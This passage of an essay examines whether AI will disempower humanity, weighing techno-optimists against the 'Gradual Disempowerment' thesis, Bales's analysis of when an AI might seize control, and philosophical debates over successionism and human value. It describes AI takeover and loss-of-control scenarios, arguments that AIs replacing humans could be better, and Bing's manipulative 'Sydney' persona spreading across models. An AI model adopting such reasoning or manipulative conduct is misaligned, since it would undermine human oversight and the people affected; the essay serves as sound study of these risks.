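Andreessen is more confident in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the essay that provoked Ngo's reply. He writes that people "will always be the masters of technology" and that all the machines work for us. His main economic argument is comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is best at everything still gains by buying some things from others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary will still employ him, because typing would take time she could spend on surgery. Andreessen thinks that, for the same reason, there will always be work for people in a free market, however good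 the machines are.

But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If an AI could do the secretary's work for a dollar a day, nobody would pay him much more than that, and his rent wouldn't fall to match. Andreessen answers that technology raises wages by making workers more productive, and he cites 300 years of history. But in that time, machines took over some tasks and made people better at the rest. Once machines can do every task, people will have nothing left to become more productive at. People can also have jobs without having power, as medieval serfs did.

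Andreessen seems to care about more than comfort. He opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Someone who objects to welfare payments on those grounds ought to be appalled by Collier's nature preserve. So his calm appears to rest on the forecast that machines will go on serving people, and he gives little reason to expect that machines with their own goals would do so. The forecast also shapes his view of delay, since he calls any death that AI could have prevented, had people not held it back, "a form of murder". If AI might take power from everyone, moving quickly would carry a risk that he leaves out.

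### Cowen and the Alliance for the Future

Cowen worries more about how people will adjust to AI than about whether they will have work. At an AI conference in New York, he said that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but would change most jobs, according to Fortune (2026). Its reporter found this less reassuring than it sounds, because the psychological, social and institutional adjustment may be a harder problem than unemployment. Cowen has also appeared on a podcast run by Sana, the AI company that organised the conference. According to the episode summary, *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he thinks the main obstacle may be getting people to adopt AI rather than making it more intelligent. Productivity would then rise more slowly than many people expect, and human qualities such as initiative, taste and judgement might become more valuable.

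Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025) excerpts Avital Balwit's part of a 2025 essay she wrote with Cowen on that question. Balwit, who works at Anthropic, used to pride herself on writing 2,000 words an hour, and now calls that skill obsolete. She still writes better than the models, but they are far faster, and she expects their writing to surpass hers. Using Claude at work leaves her impressed and humbled.

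Balwit's loss of a source of pride is real, but it is different from losing a say in how society works. Cowen's calm about jobs is likewise a forecast about work and the pace of change. A slow transition would help people keep their power, since legislatures, schools and courts would have more time to adapt. But people can have good jobs without any political influence, as many did before they could vote. So we can't infer from his employment forecast what he would think of a permanent loss of power.

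The same is true of Alliance for the Future's *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration*, a short statement in favour of developing AI faster. The Alliance notes that technology has lengthened lives, reduced poverty and strengthened freedom, and it expects AI to continue this. Unlike the founders of e/acc, it puts the dignity of the individual "squarely at the center". For safety, it relies on sensible guardrails and on fixing misuse as it arises. Its calm rests on history and on confidence in human ability. But misuse is something people do with AI, and the statement doesn't discuss what to do if AI takes power from people.

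### How people could lose power without a takeover

Most of these optimists assume that if AI systems do what people tell them, people will stay in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that this doesn't follow. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people reasonably well, partly because people press them to by voting, striking or boycotting. The paper argues that a more important reason is that these systems can't function without people. If AI changes that, the reasons to treat people well become weaker, even if no AI ever rebels.

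Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she usually has money because somebody wants her work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies will make things for whoever has it. Companies will be under pressure to switch to AI workers, which don't need sleep or a minimum wage. The authors agree with Hendrycks that companies that insist on careful human oversight will lose out to competitors. People will also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which will make them easier to replace.

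Warning signs might come late. In one simplified model, wages rise at first as machines take over a growing share of tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over the last task. The optimists' and pessimists' forecasts therefore look the same for a while.

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are now, but they have less and less influence over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land and energy, though cheap entertainment might still be plentiful. The authors compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Andreessen used almost the same image to argue against a basic income, so he and his opponents seem to fear the same thing.

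Cultures depend on people too, because customs and beliefs have so far needed human minds to carry them. A cult that starves its members eventually dies out, which limits how harmful a successful belief can be. If AIs wrote most of the articles, recommended them and discussed them with one another, a belief could spread even if it ruined the people who held it. In a milder scenario, people could end up in a position like that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence over the countries they live in.

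States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator has to keep his soldiers loyal, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil money don't depend much on taxing their citizens, so they can listen to them less. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI police would need its citizens even less, and might be able to stop a protest before it began.

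There are some hopeful exceptions. Norway has earned a fortune from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so good institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them. Sympathy and law can also protect people who will never work or fight. Rich countries, for example, spend a lot on people too severely disabled to work. But in both cases, humans run the institutions that provide the protection. The Norwegian government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, and voters pay for disability benefits partly because they can imagine needing them.

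One part of society might also fail to correct another. Suppose AI takes most of the jobs and the state pays everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would depend on a state that didn't depend on them, and a government could punish its opponents by stopping their payments. The companies that own the AI would have the money to lobby the state and influence public opinion.

Obedient AIs wouldn't prevent this. Suppose every AI does exactly what its owner asks. A bank's AI judges loans so well that the bank dismisses its loan officers. A ministry's AI drafts the banking rules, and a lobbyist's AI persuades the ministry to relax them. Every owner is satisfied, and no AI has deceived anyone. Yet if the same thing happens throughout the economy, most people end up with nothing to bargain with, which none of the owners asked for. The owners would still have power for a time, but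 those who insisted on making their own decisions would lose out to those who let AI decide.

The authors don't estimate how likely this is, and each step could be weaker than they think. They admit nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it, but they think people can still intervene. Their proposals include tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

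### Whether AI can help people keep up with AI

Crawford replies to one part of this argument, the fear that an AI-run world would be too fast and complicated for people to oversee. He points out that the futurist Alvin Toffler had a similar worry in 1965, that change would bewilder and crush many people. Crawford answers that technology speeds up change but also helps people deal with it. AI could digest information, monitor events and predict what a policy would do. The legal system, which Kulveit and his co-authors fear will become incomprehensible, is already incomprehensible to anyone without legal training or the money for a lawyer. Cheap AI advice would open it to everyone.

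He is right that this would be a great help. A tenant with a good AI adviser could stand up to her landlord much better than she can today. But the landlord would have an adviser too, and if legal advice were free for everyone, lawmakers would have less reason to keep the rules simple. The law could become so complicated that even experts would have to ask an AI what it meant.

A definition of control helps show how much the reply achieves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. To have control, people must keep setting and revising their goals, and have some way to sense what is happening, decide what to do and act on it. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way (*requisite variety*). A goalkeeper who can dive only to the left won't save a shot to the right,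 even if he clearly sees it coming. Finally, the parts of whatever people use to reach their goals must not work against one another.

Chin and colleagues hold that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, which supports Crawford's picture of the board of directors. A director who can't read the company's software can still decide what the company does.

A city council might let AI run the water supply and the budget. AI assistants could keep the councillors informed and explain the options, so they could sense and decide. But if they rejected the AI's plan and no engineer remembered how to run the pumps without the AI, they would understand the problem and be unable to act. They might also never reject the plan, because everything they knew about the water supply came from the AI that had proposed it.

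Crawford's answer would be to consult a different AI, which might work if the models were different enough. Kulveit and his co-authors give an example that casts some doubt on whether they are. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes manipulative character called Sydney. Conversations people posted and newspaper stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's, would then take on the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that models from rival companies can pick up the same faults because they learn from much the same internet.

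Helping people understand the world also doesn't address the main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about incentives. The citizens of an oil-rich dictatorship often understand their government very well but have no way to make it care about them, and an AI that explained the law to them wouldn't give them one. Crawford's best answer is that people will still own the machines. But, as with Barnett's retired humans, owning property would help only as long as the state kept enforcing the law for people it didn't need.

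### Power over people and power to do things

Some of the disagreement comes from people using "power" to mean different things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales separates *power-over*, the ability to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from *power-to*, the ability to do a wide range of things. He points out that only some kinds of power come at someone else's expense. A person who gains illegitimate power over another does so at the other's expense, but a researcher who cures cancer may gain wealth and influence while giving her patients more power to live as they like. So people don't necessarily lose power when AI gains it.

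In the optimists' favour, AI could become immensely capable and leave everybody better able to pursue their own ends, as electricity did. It could also direct people in some matters without wronging them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach, who has considerable power over the team but uses it with the players' consent and for their benefit.

He then describes three ways people could lose power. *Domination* is AI using illegitimate power over people, *incapacitation* is people losing the ability to build good lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In one of his scenarios, people keep the Earth and flourish there, while AIs control the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation in which people have no say.

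Crawford and Andreessen mostly promise more power-to. With 100 assistants, someone could make a film, start a company or learn any subject, and might find it much easier to deal with officials. But she would have no more influence over the direction of civilisation than before, and perhaps less, since everybody else would have assistants too and AIs would make more of the decisions. So the optimists could be right about individual lives and Kulveit and his co-authors right about collective power. Hoffman's definition of agency covers both, so he has more reason than Crawford and Andreessen to worry about this combination.

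Bales gives reasons to be less certain that AIs will suddenly take over. An AI would probably try to seize control of civilisation only if it had goals on a vast scale, and nobody knows whether AIs will have them. Force may also be riskier for an AI than trade, because people would fight back, perhaps with help from other AIs. An AI would want to control people only while it was strong enough to do so and still needed their labour or feared their resistance. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone and isn't sure that it exists. He guesses that AIs won't seek power without limit, partly because people will take precautions.

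These doubts are less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any AI to want power. According to Bales, an AI outside the Goldilocks zone because it had no use for human labour would have less reason to dominate people. But according to Kulveit and his co-authors, people whose labour nobody needs have lost their bargaining power. Both can be true, in which case AIs would leave people alone and people would have no influence over them. Bales also sets aside a different route to disempowerment, in which the world becomes too complicated for people to steer, so his conclusions don't rule it out.

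### People managing AI in 2026

In March 2026, Crawford described trying the kind of management he had predicted. For six weeks he had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make software for himself, including a to-do list and a game to teach his young daughter addition. A year earlier, AI had helped him write a program, but he had to direct it in detail. Now he could explain what he wanted, and the agent would build it.

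His account supports the forecast that people will move up to directing the work. He decided what to make, judged the results and taught the agents better habits, and he enjoyed it enormously. But three or four agents working at once took up all his attention, because he had to review their work and choose what they should do next. Somebody with 100 assistants would have to leave nearly all the supervision to other AIs. This could work, since executives already run companies of thousands by relying on managers they trust, but the assistants' honesty would then matter more than the owner's diligence.

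He could manage the agents because he had spent almost twenty years in the technology industry. At one point, Claude Code talked him out of writing a plan first, and the program soon filled up with bugs. He realised that the agent hadn't been writing automated tests, a basic precaution, and trained it to write them. He doubts that someone without his background could make an app of any size this way. Yet he gained his experience by doing and managing the kind of work that agents now do. If young programmers expect AI to take that work, fewer will learn it, as Kulveit and his co-authors predict, and people who notice missing tests will be harder to find.

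Crawford thinks this skill won't matter for long. He expects that in a year or so, teams of agents will be able to plan, build and review software for a client with only a vague idea, who would then be more like a customer than a manager. He expects AI to transform law and accounting in the same way. A customer can easily tell whether a to-do app works, but may not discover a bad clause in a contract or a mistake in a company's accounts for years. People already rely on human lawyers and accountants whose work they can't judge, with some protection from professional licences and lawsuits. Equivalent safeguards for AI would matter more than each customer's vigilance.

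He is one enthusiast describing small programs he made for his own use. He also mentions a larger experiment at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, where a big team of agents tried to build a web browser from scratch. The work was chaotic when all the agents shared one task list, but went better when some agents only planned and others carried out the plans, so AIs can do some of the managing too. But the agents didn't have to decide what a browser should do, because detailed specifications already existed.

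Results like these are consistent with both views. Crawford would expect people to supervise while AI did more of the work, and Kulveit and his co-authors would expect companies under competitive pressure to hand that work over quickly. To choose between them, we would need to know what the supervision involved. If the supervisors often overruled the AI and would notice a serious mistake, they would be directors in Crawford's sense. If they approved nearly everything because they lacked time to check it closely, they would be on the way to losing control, though the arrangement might look the same from outside.

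## Whether human beings matter in a way AI could not replace

Optimists who expect people to stay in charge of AI can put off asking why that matters. Few humanists have needed an answer because, as an essayist in Palladium observes, most people take the value of human beings for granted. The obvious answer is that people can reason, feel and choose, but an AI might one day do all three, perhaps better than we do. It would then be unclear why anyone should mind if AIs did these things instead of us.

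Some people love humanity for its capacities. In The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, the literary critic Adam Kirsch quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who loves humanity "because of our capacity to flourish" and not because we are Homo sapiens. Ord thinks reaching our full potential would probably turn us into something beyond today's humanity. Other humanists value human beings as such. Newborn babies can't reason, and people with severe dementia may have lost the ability, but almost nobody thinks a clever machine could take their place. Valuing the species easily explains this, though it invites the charge of speciesism that Larry Page made against Musk.

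### Adding up welfare in three futures

An invented example shows how much depends on the standard someone uses. Suppose that people could choose between three futures:

- **A:** 10 billion people live well and govern themselves.
- **B:** No humans remain. 10 trillion AIs live as well as the people in A, if AIs have experiences at all. The probability that they do is p.
- **C:** The AIs of B exist alongside 10 billion people, who are comfortable but powerless.

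Let one good life count as one unit of welfare. A is then worth 10 billion units. B is worth 10 trillion if the AIs have experiences and nothing if they don't, so its expected value is p × 10 trillion. B comes out ahead of A when

p × 10 trillion > 10 billion

which means when p is more than 0.001, or one chance in a thousand. Someone who is 99% sure that AIs feel nothing would still value B at 100 billion units, ten times as much as A.

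C contains everything of value in B, plus the people. If a comfortable but powerless life is worth w units, C is worth

p × 10 trillion + w × 10 billion

As long as w is more than zero, C beats B, whatever p is. So someone who accepts this calculation has no reason to want people gone if keeping them takes nothing from the AIs. C also beats A when p is more than (1 − w)/1,000. For example, if losing power makes a life a fifth less good, w is 0.8 and p only has to be above one in 5,000.

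C's advantage over B depends on people not using up anything the AIs need. Shiller's case for replacement assumed that land and energy are limited. If the resources that keep one person alive could support k extra AIs, replacing her would gain kp units and lose w. With p at 1% and w at 0.8, replacing her would be a net gain once k passed 80.

Other standards rank the three futures differently:

| Standard | Ranking |
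|---|---|
| Total expected welfare, with p above 0.001 | C, then B, then A |
| Human well-being | A and C level if people are equally well off in both, then B |
| Human agency | A, then C, then B |
| Welfare of people now alive | Depends on how each future comes about |

Only the agency standard puts A alone in first place. Someone who judges by human well-being would prefer C to A if the AIs' medicine made people healthier. C ranks above B on agency because its inhabitants can still choose their friends, homes and hobbies. But humans have no collective self-government in B or C, so someone who cared only about that would have no reason to prefer C to B.

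How bad B is for people now alive depends on how the change happens. If it begins with a massacre, B is the worst of the three for them. If they live out long and comfortable lives while birth rates fall, they lose little, unless they mind that nobody will come after them.

There are good reasons to distrust the welfare sum. The 1% in the example is the chance that this kind of AI can feel anything, so it applies to all 10 trillion together. That leaves a 99% chance that B would contain no one who feels anything, with no people left to notice the mistake. A large enough number of AIs can also outweigh almost any doubt. With 10 quadrillion of them, a one-in-a-million chance that they have experiences would put B level with A. Someone could reasonably refuse to bet everyone's future on odds like these. Someone who cared about average welfare would also have no reason to prefer B, since the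 AIs live no better than the people in A.

### The argument that something better could always replace people

These objections would protect humanity only while people were unsure about AI consciousness, or while AIs lived no better than people. If scientists proved that AIs felt joy and grief more deeply than we do, a successionist could ask a humanist what makes human life valuable. If she says happiness, knowledge, love or choice, some other being could in principle have more of it, so she ought to welcome that being as a replacement. If she names nothing and says she just wants people to continue, the AIs can likewise just want the planet for themselves, and the stronger side will get its way.

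Part of this argument relies on treating value as a single quantity, and maximising a simple quantity often gives bad results. Complexity, which people sometimes say makes humans special, is an example. By a standard mathematical measure, the most complex string of letters is a random one, and nobody would swap a novel for random letters of the same length. So a humanist can reject a replacement that merely scores highly on a definition of value. But that objection doesn't apply to an AI civilisation with better novels, deeper friendships and more freedom, which would surpass us on everything she cares about.

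A stronger reply is that valuing something doesn't always mean wanting as much of it as possible. A father may love his daughter for her curiosity and humour, but he wouldn't trade her for a funnier and more curious child. A doctor who values human life doesn't kill one patient so that the patient's organs can save five others. The capacities that make people valuable can be reasons to respect each person who has them. An AI with the same capacities would deserve respect too, but that wouldn't give it a right to replace anyone.

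This forbids killing people or driving them out, but not a peaceful succession through falling birth rates. As with Crawford's egoism, a humanist can object to such a succession only if she cares whether humanity continues, and not just how people treat those who exist.

The humanist also does not have to accept that the stronger side should win. A general rule gives people the right to keep their own kidneys, without having to prove that they would make the best use of them. Similarly, a rule that each community may continue and run its own affairs could protect humanity without ranking it above AIs. It would also protect AIs, once there were any with interests of their own, while forbidding them to take everything.

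### Value to someone

Samuel rejects the successionists' demand for a comparison. She writes in Vox that value is "always value to someone", and that "we're valuable to us". She recalls an old Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one reading "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me". She thinks successionists have forgotten the second slip.

Her claim leaves no neutral position from which B is better than A, but also none from which A is better than B, and the AIs in B would be valuable to themselves. The claim also leaves open who "we" are. After the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he was fine with humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. He is one of us, but he doesn't seem to value our survival much.

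The philosopher Bernard Williams worked out a similar view in more detail in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death. He starts with the old belief that humans have some definite importance to the cosmos. Renaissance admirers of man thought we were splendid. Luther thought we were wretched, but that God cared enormously about it. Williams suspected Bertrand Russell of the same assumption when Russell dwelt on how small and short-lived humans are in a vast universe, though Russell rated our importance very low. Williams thinks they are all wrong, because there is no cosmic measure of importance. In his view, people who feel that human life is absurd think we have failed a test of cosmic importance, when no such test exists. Faggella may be making the same mistake when he urges people to ask "the cosmic questions".

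Williams concludes that people matter from a human point of view, which is the only one we have. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer want a better reason than "they're human", such as self-awareness or rationality. Williams asks why those properties should count as reasons when being human doesn't, since we value human beings as well as self-awareness and rationality. Anyone who says that a universe with more rationality is simply better is again relying on the idea of cosmic importance.

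The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* object that people can criticise human privilege without claiming to speak for the cosmos, since a human who sides with non-humans also does so from a human point of view. Shiller could accept everything Williams says about the universe and reply that he, as a human, cares more about how well lives go than about whose lives they are. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams but largely accepts this point. On Grau's reading, Williams has no real argument against someone who values reason and feeling but not humanity as such, except that this person's values have no firmer basis than anyone else's.

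So Williams achieves a draw, which still helps humanists. The replacement argument was supposed to show that it is irrational to want humanity to continue unless one can justify it by a more general value. If successionists have nothing deeper to appeal to, humanists don't owe them that justification.

Williams also objects to the kind of adding up that ranks B above A. Many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who knows everyone's experiences and gives them all equal weight. Williams thinks that taking on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone whose actions it guided would destroy the planet if they could. Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu reply that the observer would also feel the world's happiness. Grau doubts that this would be much comfort, and compares it to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Alyosha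 says he would not build a happy world on the torture of one child.

Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument here. A health minister can use statistics on deaths without feeling every bereavement, and someone can likewise compare total welfare without experiencing all of it. The objection also gives a humanist little support, since someone who would destroy the planet out of pity is not on humanity's side.

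### The visitors who mean well

Williams's most useful example for AI is about aliens who are good-looking, reasonable and extremely benevolent, and who have run peaceful societies far more successfully than we have. They have found that too much self-assertion by a species, or even too much cultural independence, leads to trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our culture. Williams expects some humans to collaborate on principle, and others to resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He thinks the resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we give someone special consideration for being human.

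The aliens' proposal is very close to future C. Nobody dies and everyone may be calmer and healthier, but people no longer decide how to live together. Williams's aliens interfere because they are kind. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011), a post on animal experiments, argues instead that a truly moral alien civilisation wouldn't interfere with a less advanced one, so only hostile aliens would force us to choose sides. But parents and governments often override people for their own good, so it would be rash to assume that a very wise AI would never do so.

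Grau discusses two different replies to Williams, from Savulescu and Singer. Savulescu thinks that people could resist being killed by superior beings out of self-interest, even if morality might favour the superior beings. He also writes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever call for humanity's removal. But if the only alternative were much greater injustice and misery, he would reject loyalty to the species and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

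Singer's answer is consistent, and less alarming than it sounds, because he is talking about preventing misery. The choice between A and B involves no misery, since the people in A already live well. Someone could agree with Singer that loyalty shouldn't count against preventing a great evil and still think it can count against having a larger number of happy strangers.

Grau attributes the disagreement to a difference in philosophical temperament. Singer and Savulescu are willing to revise ordinary moral beliefs when a theory requires it, while Williams doubts that theories have that much authority. Grau isn't hopeful that argument will ever bring the two sides together.

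### Whether partiality to humans is speciesism

Williams thinks that putting humans first is unlike racism or sexism. Racists who had to justify themselves usually went beyond "he's black" and made false claims about intelligence or character, which at least looked like relevant reasons. People who put humans first often give no further reason and don't seem to need one. As Grau reports, Savulescu answers that this is an accident of history, since racists could have treated race as a reason in itself. Savulescu is right that the difference isn't enough, and Williams himself says it doesn't prove that the human preference isn't a prejudice.

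Williams also points out that no other animal can ask humans to justify themselves. A man who thinks the only question about women is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because women can speak for themselves. With other animals, Williams says, it is the only question there could be. AI may differ from other animals in this respect. A chatbot can already write an essay against human privilege, although this doesn't show that it has a grievance. If an AI could really reflect on its position and object to it, humans would owe it an answer.

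A good answer depends on what people want to do. According to *Science and Speciesism*, critics of speciesism rely on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. If an AI were in real pain, a technician who could stop the pain by pressing a key but didn't bother because the AI was only a machine would break this principle. But if AIs asked to govern humanity because they would do it better, people could refuse without giving the AIs' interests less weight, just as they could refuse rule by a foreign government.

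A racist might try the same defence. Supporters of apartheid sometimes said that white South Africans only wanted to govern themselves, but white South Africans also governed a black majority that had no vote in national elections, so it wasn't self-government. By the same test, if 10 trillion conscious AIs lived among 10 billion people, human rule over all of them wouldn't be self-government. Giving each AI a vote wouldn't solve the problem, because humans would then have about one vote in a thousand, and C would come about democratically.

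As with Barnett's peaceful transfer, the decision to create such AIs matters more than any later one. Once they exist, people couldn't return from C to A without destroying or expelling trillions of beings who might matter as much as humans do. A humanist who takes AI welfare seriously therefore has a stronger reason for caution than one who thinks machines can never matter.

Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, because it is only a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of the population is made of silicon instead of carbon, and thinks we wouldn't be much bothered. Grau agrees that we wouldn't be, but concludes that the idea of a human being that people care about is older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours.

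Grau's answer makes the boundary of humanity less clear, though. The silicon neighbours count as human because they grew up among us, married us and buried their parents beside ours. An artificial being that lived the same way might have a fair claim to count as human too. Being conscious, or having learned to talk from our books, is not enough to give the 10 trillion AIs of future B that claim.

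Williams also observes that many people distrust group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans now dominate every other species, so "humans first" can sound like bullying. If AIs became far more powerful than people, humans would need that loyalty most, and it would sound more like a small nation's wish to survive. The charge of speciesism would then lose much of its force.

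### How much of the future humans may claim

A humanist could go too far in the other direction by wanting every later mind, for billions of years, to share her values. That is much more than the right to run her own affairs. In his essays on "otherness and control in the age of AGI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the concern that people who work on AI alignment want an inappropriate degree of control over the values that will guide the future. He thinks it is important to remember, when considering this concern, that our own values include pluralism, tolerance, helpfulness and openness to different values.

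So a humanist can be faithful to human values and still want to leave room for others, because that wish is itself a human value. A parent who prizes independence may be proud when her son disagrees with her about religion. This suggests a fourth future, D, in which the people of A govern themselves and the 10 trillion AIs live as they like somewhere else. Its expected value is p × 10 trillion + 10 billion, which is at least as high as C's and higher than A's or B's. Even someone who only adds up welfare should want people to keep their power in D, unless that makes the AIs worse off. Grau notes that Williams had already considered a choice between a confederation with aliens and a non-aggression pact, which would be two ways to arrange D.

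D may not last. If AIs outnumbered people a thousand to one, they might keep the agreement only as long as they wanted to. People could try to build AIs that valued tolerance as much as people do, but that would mean controlling the AIs' values, which D was meant to avoid. That control seems forgivable, since a tolerant AI would still be free to disagree with us about nearly everything else. But tolerance needs limits. A humanist can let AIs make art she can't understand, but she shouldn't let them torture one another, so she can't promise never to interfere.

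### Enhanced humans and replaced humans

Future A doesn't specify what its 10 billion people are like. They might live for 300 years or have computers in their heads. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) says that people who favour genetic enhancement tend to think that belonging to our species isn't special. This suggests that a humanist who relies on loyalty to the species ought to oppose enhancement, and that one who accepts enhancement has no objection to replacement.

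Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) shows how someone can end up in this position. He describes two groups that look forward to the end of humanity's reign. Some environmentalists think the Earth would be better off without us, while transhumanists want us to become, or give way to, something better. In *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, he warns that such ideas could transform politics within decades. In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*, the humanist writer finds an old-fashioned sense of sin in the wish for an Earth without people. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) disputes the symmetry between the two groups, and the comparison does seem unfair to people who only want to cure ageing.

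Kirsch finds it hard to say where medicine ends and the abolition of humanity begins. IVF once seemed sinister to many, but some eight million people have now been born through it. By one definition, about a tenth of Americans were already cyborgs in 1999 because they had devices such as pacemakers and artificial joints. The bioethicist Leon Kass thinks our disgust at things like cloning can express a wisdom we can't fully put into words. Kirsch answers that racial mixing and homosexuality once disgusted people too. He concludes that drawing an arbitrary line against further change is "the classic posture of the reactionary" and doesn't fit with the freedom, reason and moral autonomy that humanists admire.

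Charles T. Rubin thinks Kirsch gives up much too easily. Rubin's 2023 review in The New Atlantis, *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, describes Kirsch as a distinguished humanist who sets out the case for human extinction and finds no solid grounds to reject it. Kirsch ends up praising the high ethical ambition of people who would sacrifice humanity to something greater, then hopes that he and his readers won't have the bad luck to be born into the last generation. Rubin calls this irresponsible because Kirsch would leave others to face the consequences of ideas he has helped to spread.

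Rubin also answers several of Kirsch's arguments. Kass treats disgust as a reason to think harder, and never claimed that all disgust was wise. The fact that we may be able to upload our minds doesn't mean we should. Humanity will probably die out some day, but that doesn't justify ending it, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't justify suicide or murder. Rubin also doesn't accept that humanists would betray freedom and reason by resisting the advocates of extinction, since it isn't clear that those advocates stand for either.

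Rubin's own case for humanity rests on the connection between generations. It makes sense for people to work for ends they won't live to see because their descendants will benefit. Kirsch admits that our projects would seem absurd if we knew that the species would disappear in fifty years. Rubin thinks that making extinction a goal would have the same effect, and asks why anyone would then maintain institutions or have children. This argument is convincing if nothing comes after us, but less so if AIs take over our work, since a scientist might be glad to think that an AI would finish what she started. Rubin expects superintelligent successors to be incomprehensible to us, but Moravec and Hanson would say that they can still be our heirs.

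The review doesn't settle how much enhancement a humanist should accept, and Samuel wants a new humanism that answers that question. Pope Leo, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, asks people to "remain profoundly human". Samuel thinks this kind of humanism allows technology that cures disease but not technology that augments the species. She finds it inadequate because humans have never been a fixed category. A farming diet changed the shape of our jaws, and she doesn't expect people to look the same in a thousand years, let alone a million. She wants humanists to say what our species should become, instead of leaving that question to successionists.

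In an interview with Samuel reposted as *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor agrees that people need a new humanism. She says that classical humanism was speciesist and that its ideal human was heavily gendered and racialised. That ideal was also an entirely self-determining individual who rose above the networks of care that hold communities together. Vallor thinks the ideal is both unattainable and undesirable.

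If humanity isn't a fixed list of traits, no particular trait can mark the point where enhancement becomes replacement. A better test might be whether people are directing the change. Suppose one generation of a family accepts better memories, the next accepts much longer lives, and the one after that links its brains to computers. After ten such steps, the descendants might be stranger to their ancestors than some AIs would be. But each generation knew something about the step it chose, raised its own children, and could have stopped. If a company builds new beings and hands them the world, most people have no say in the change. By this test, a population of enhanced people who govern themselves is still a version of A.

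The test gives a sensible result for the proposal of a biologist Samuel met at the symposium. He wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans, and then he wanted to "take it off the leash" so that it controlled its own evolution and ours. Only a select group of people would make it through. He called this a merger, but everyone left behind would be replaced, and even the chosen few would no longer be directing the change.

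Other cases are harder. Parents who edit an embryo's genes decide for someone who can't agree, though parents already make enormous decisions for their children. If employers hired only people with brain implants, many people would get one to find work, and nobody would have chosen the overall result, much as in gradual disempowerment. People may also come to approve of each change because the previous one altered what they cared about. Moving slowly would help. So would protecting the vote and place in society of people who refused the changes, because they could still point out what the others had lost.

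Vallor's emphasis on care also bears on AIs. If human life matters largely because people look after and depend on one another, an AI that really took part in this might belong among us, whatever it was made of. Someone who thinks this way can welcome such an AI and still refuse a future without people, because the relationships she values would end with them. AIs might have friendships of their own in that future, perhaps better than ours. She would have to reply that our friendships matter to us, as Samuel does about value.

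## Do humanist values explain who is alarmed?

A person can love humanity for any of these reasons and still not worry about AI, because she doesn't expect it to take anything from us. Her worry depends on how bad she thinks it would be for people to lose their power, and on how likely she thinks that is. As a rough rule,

worry = probability of the loss × badness of the loss

Suppose one writer rates the badness of human disempowerment at 100 and gives it a 5% chance, while another rates it at 10 and gives it a 50% chance. The expected badness is 5 for both, so they might sound equally worried, although the first thinks disempowerment would be ten times as bad. Successionists rate its badness at zero or less, so no forecast of it will alarm them by itself.

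The rule is crude, since a small chance of a permanent loss frightens some people more than a larger chance of a temporary one, but it suggests two comparisons. If values explain who is alarmed, then among writers who expect AI to take power, those who value human agency for its own sake should be alarmed and the rest calm. If forecasts explain it, then among writers who value human agency, those who expect AI to take power should be alarmed and the rest calm. Both explanations can be right, because the comparisons involve different groups of writers.

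### Eleven writers

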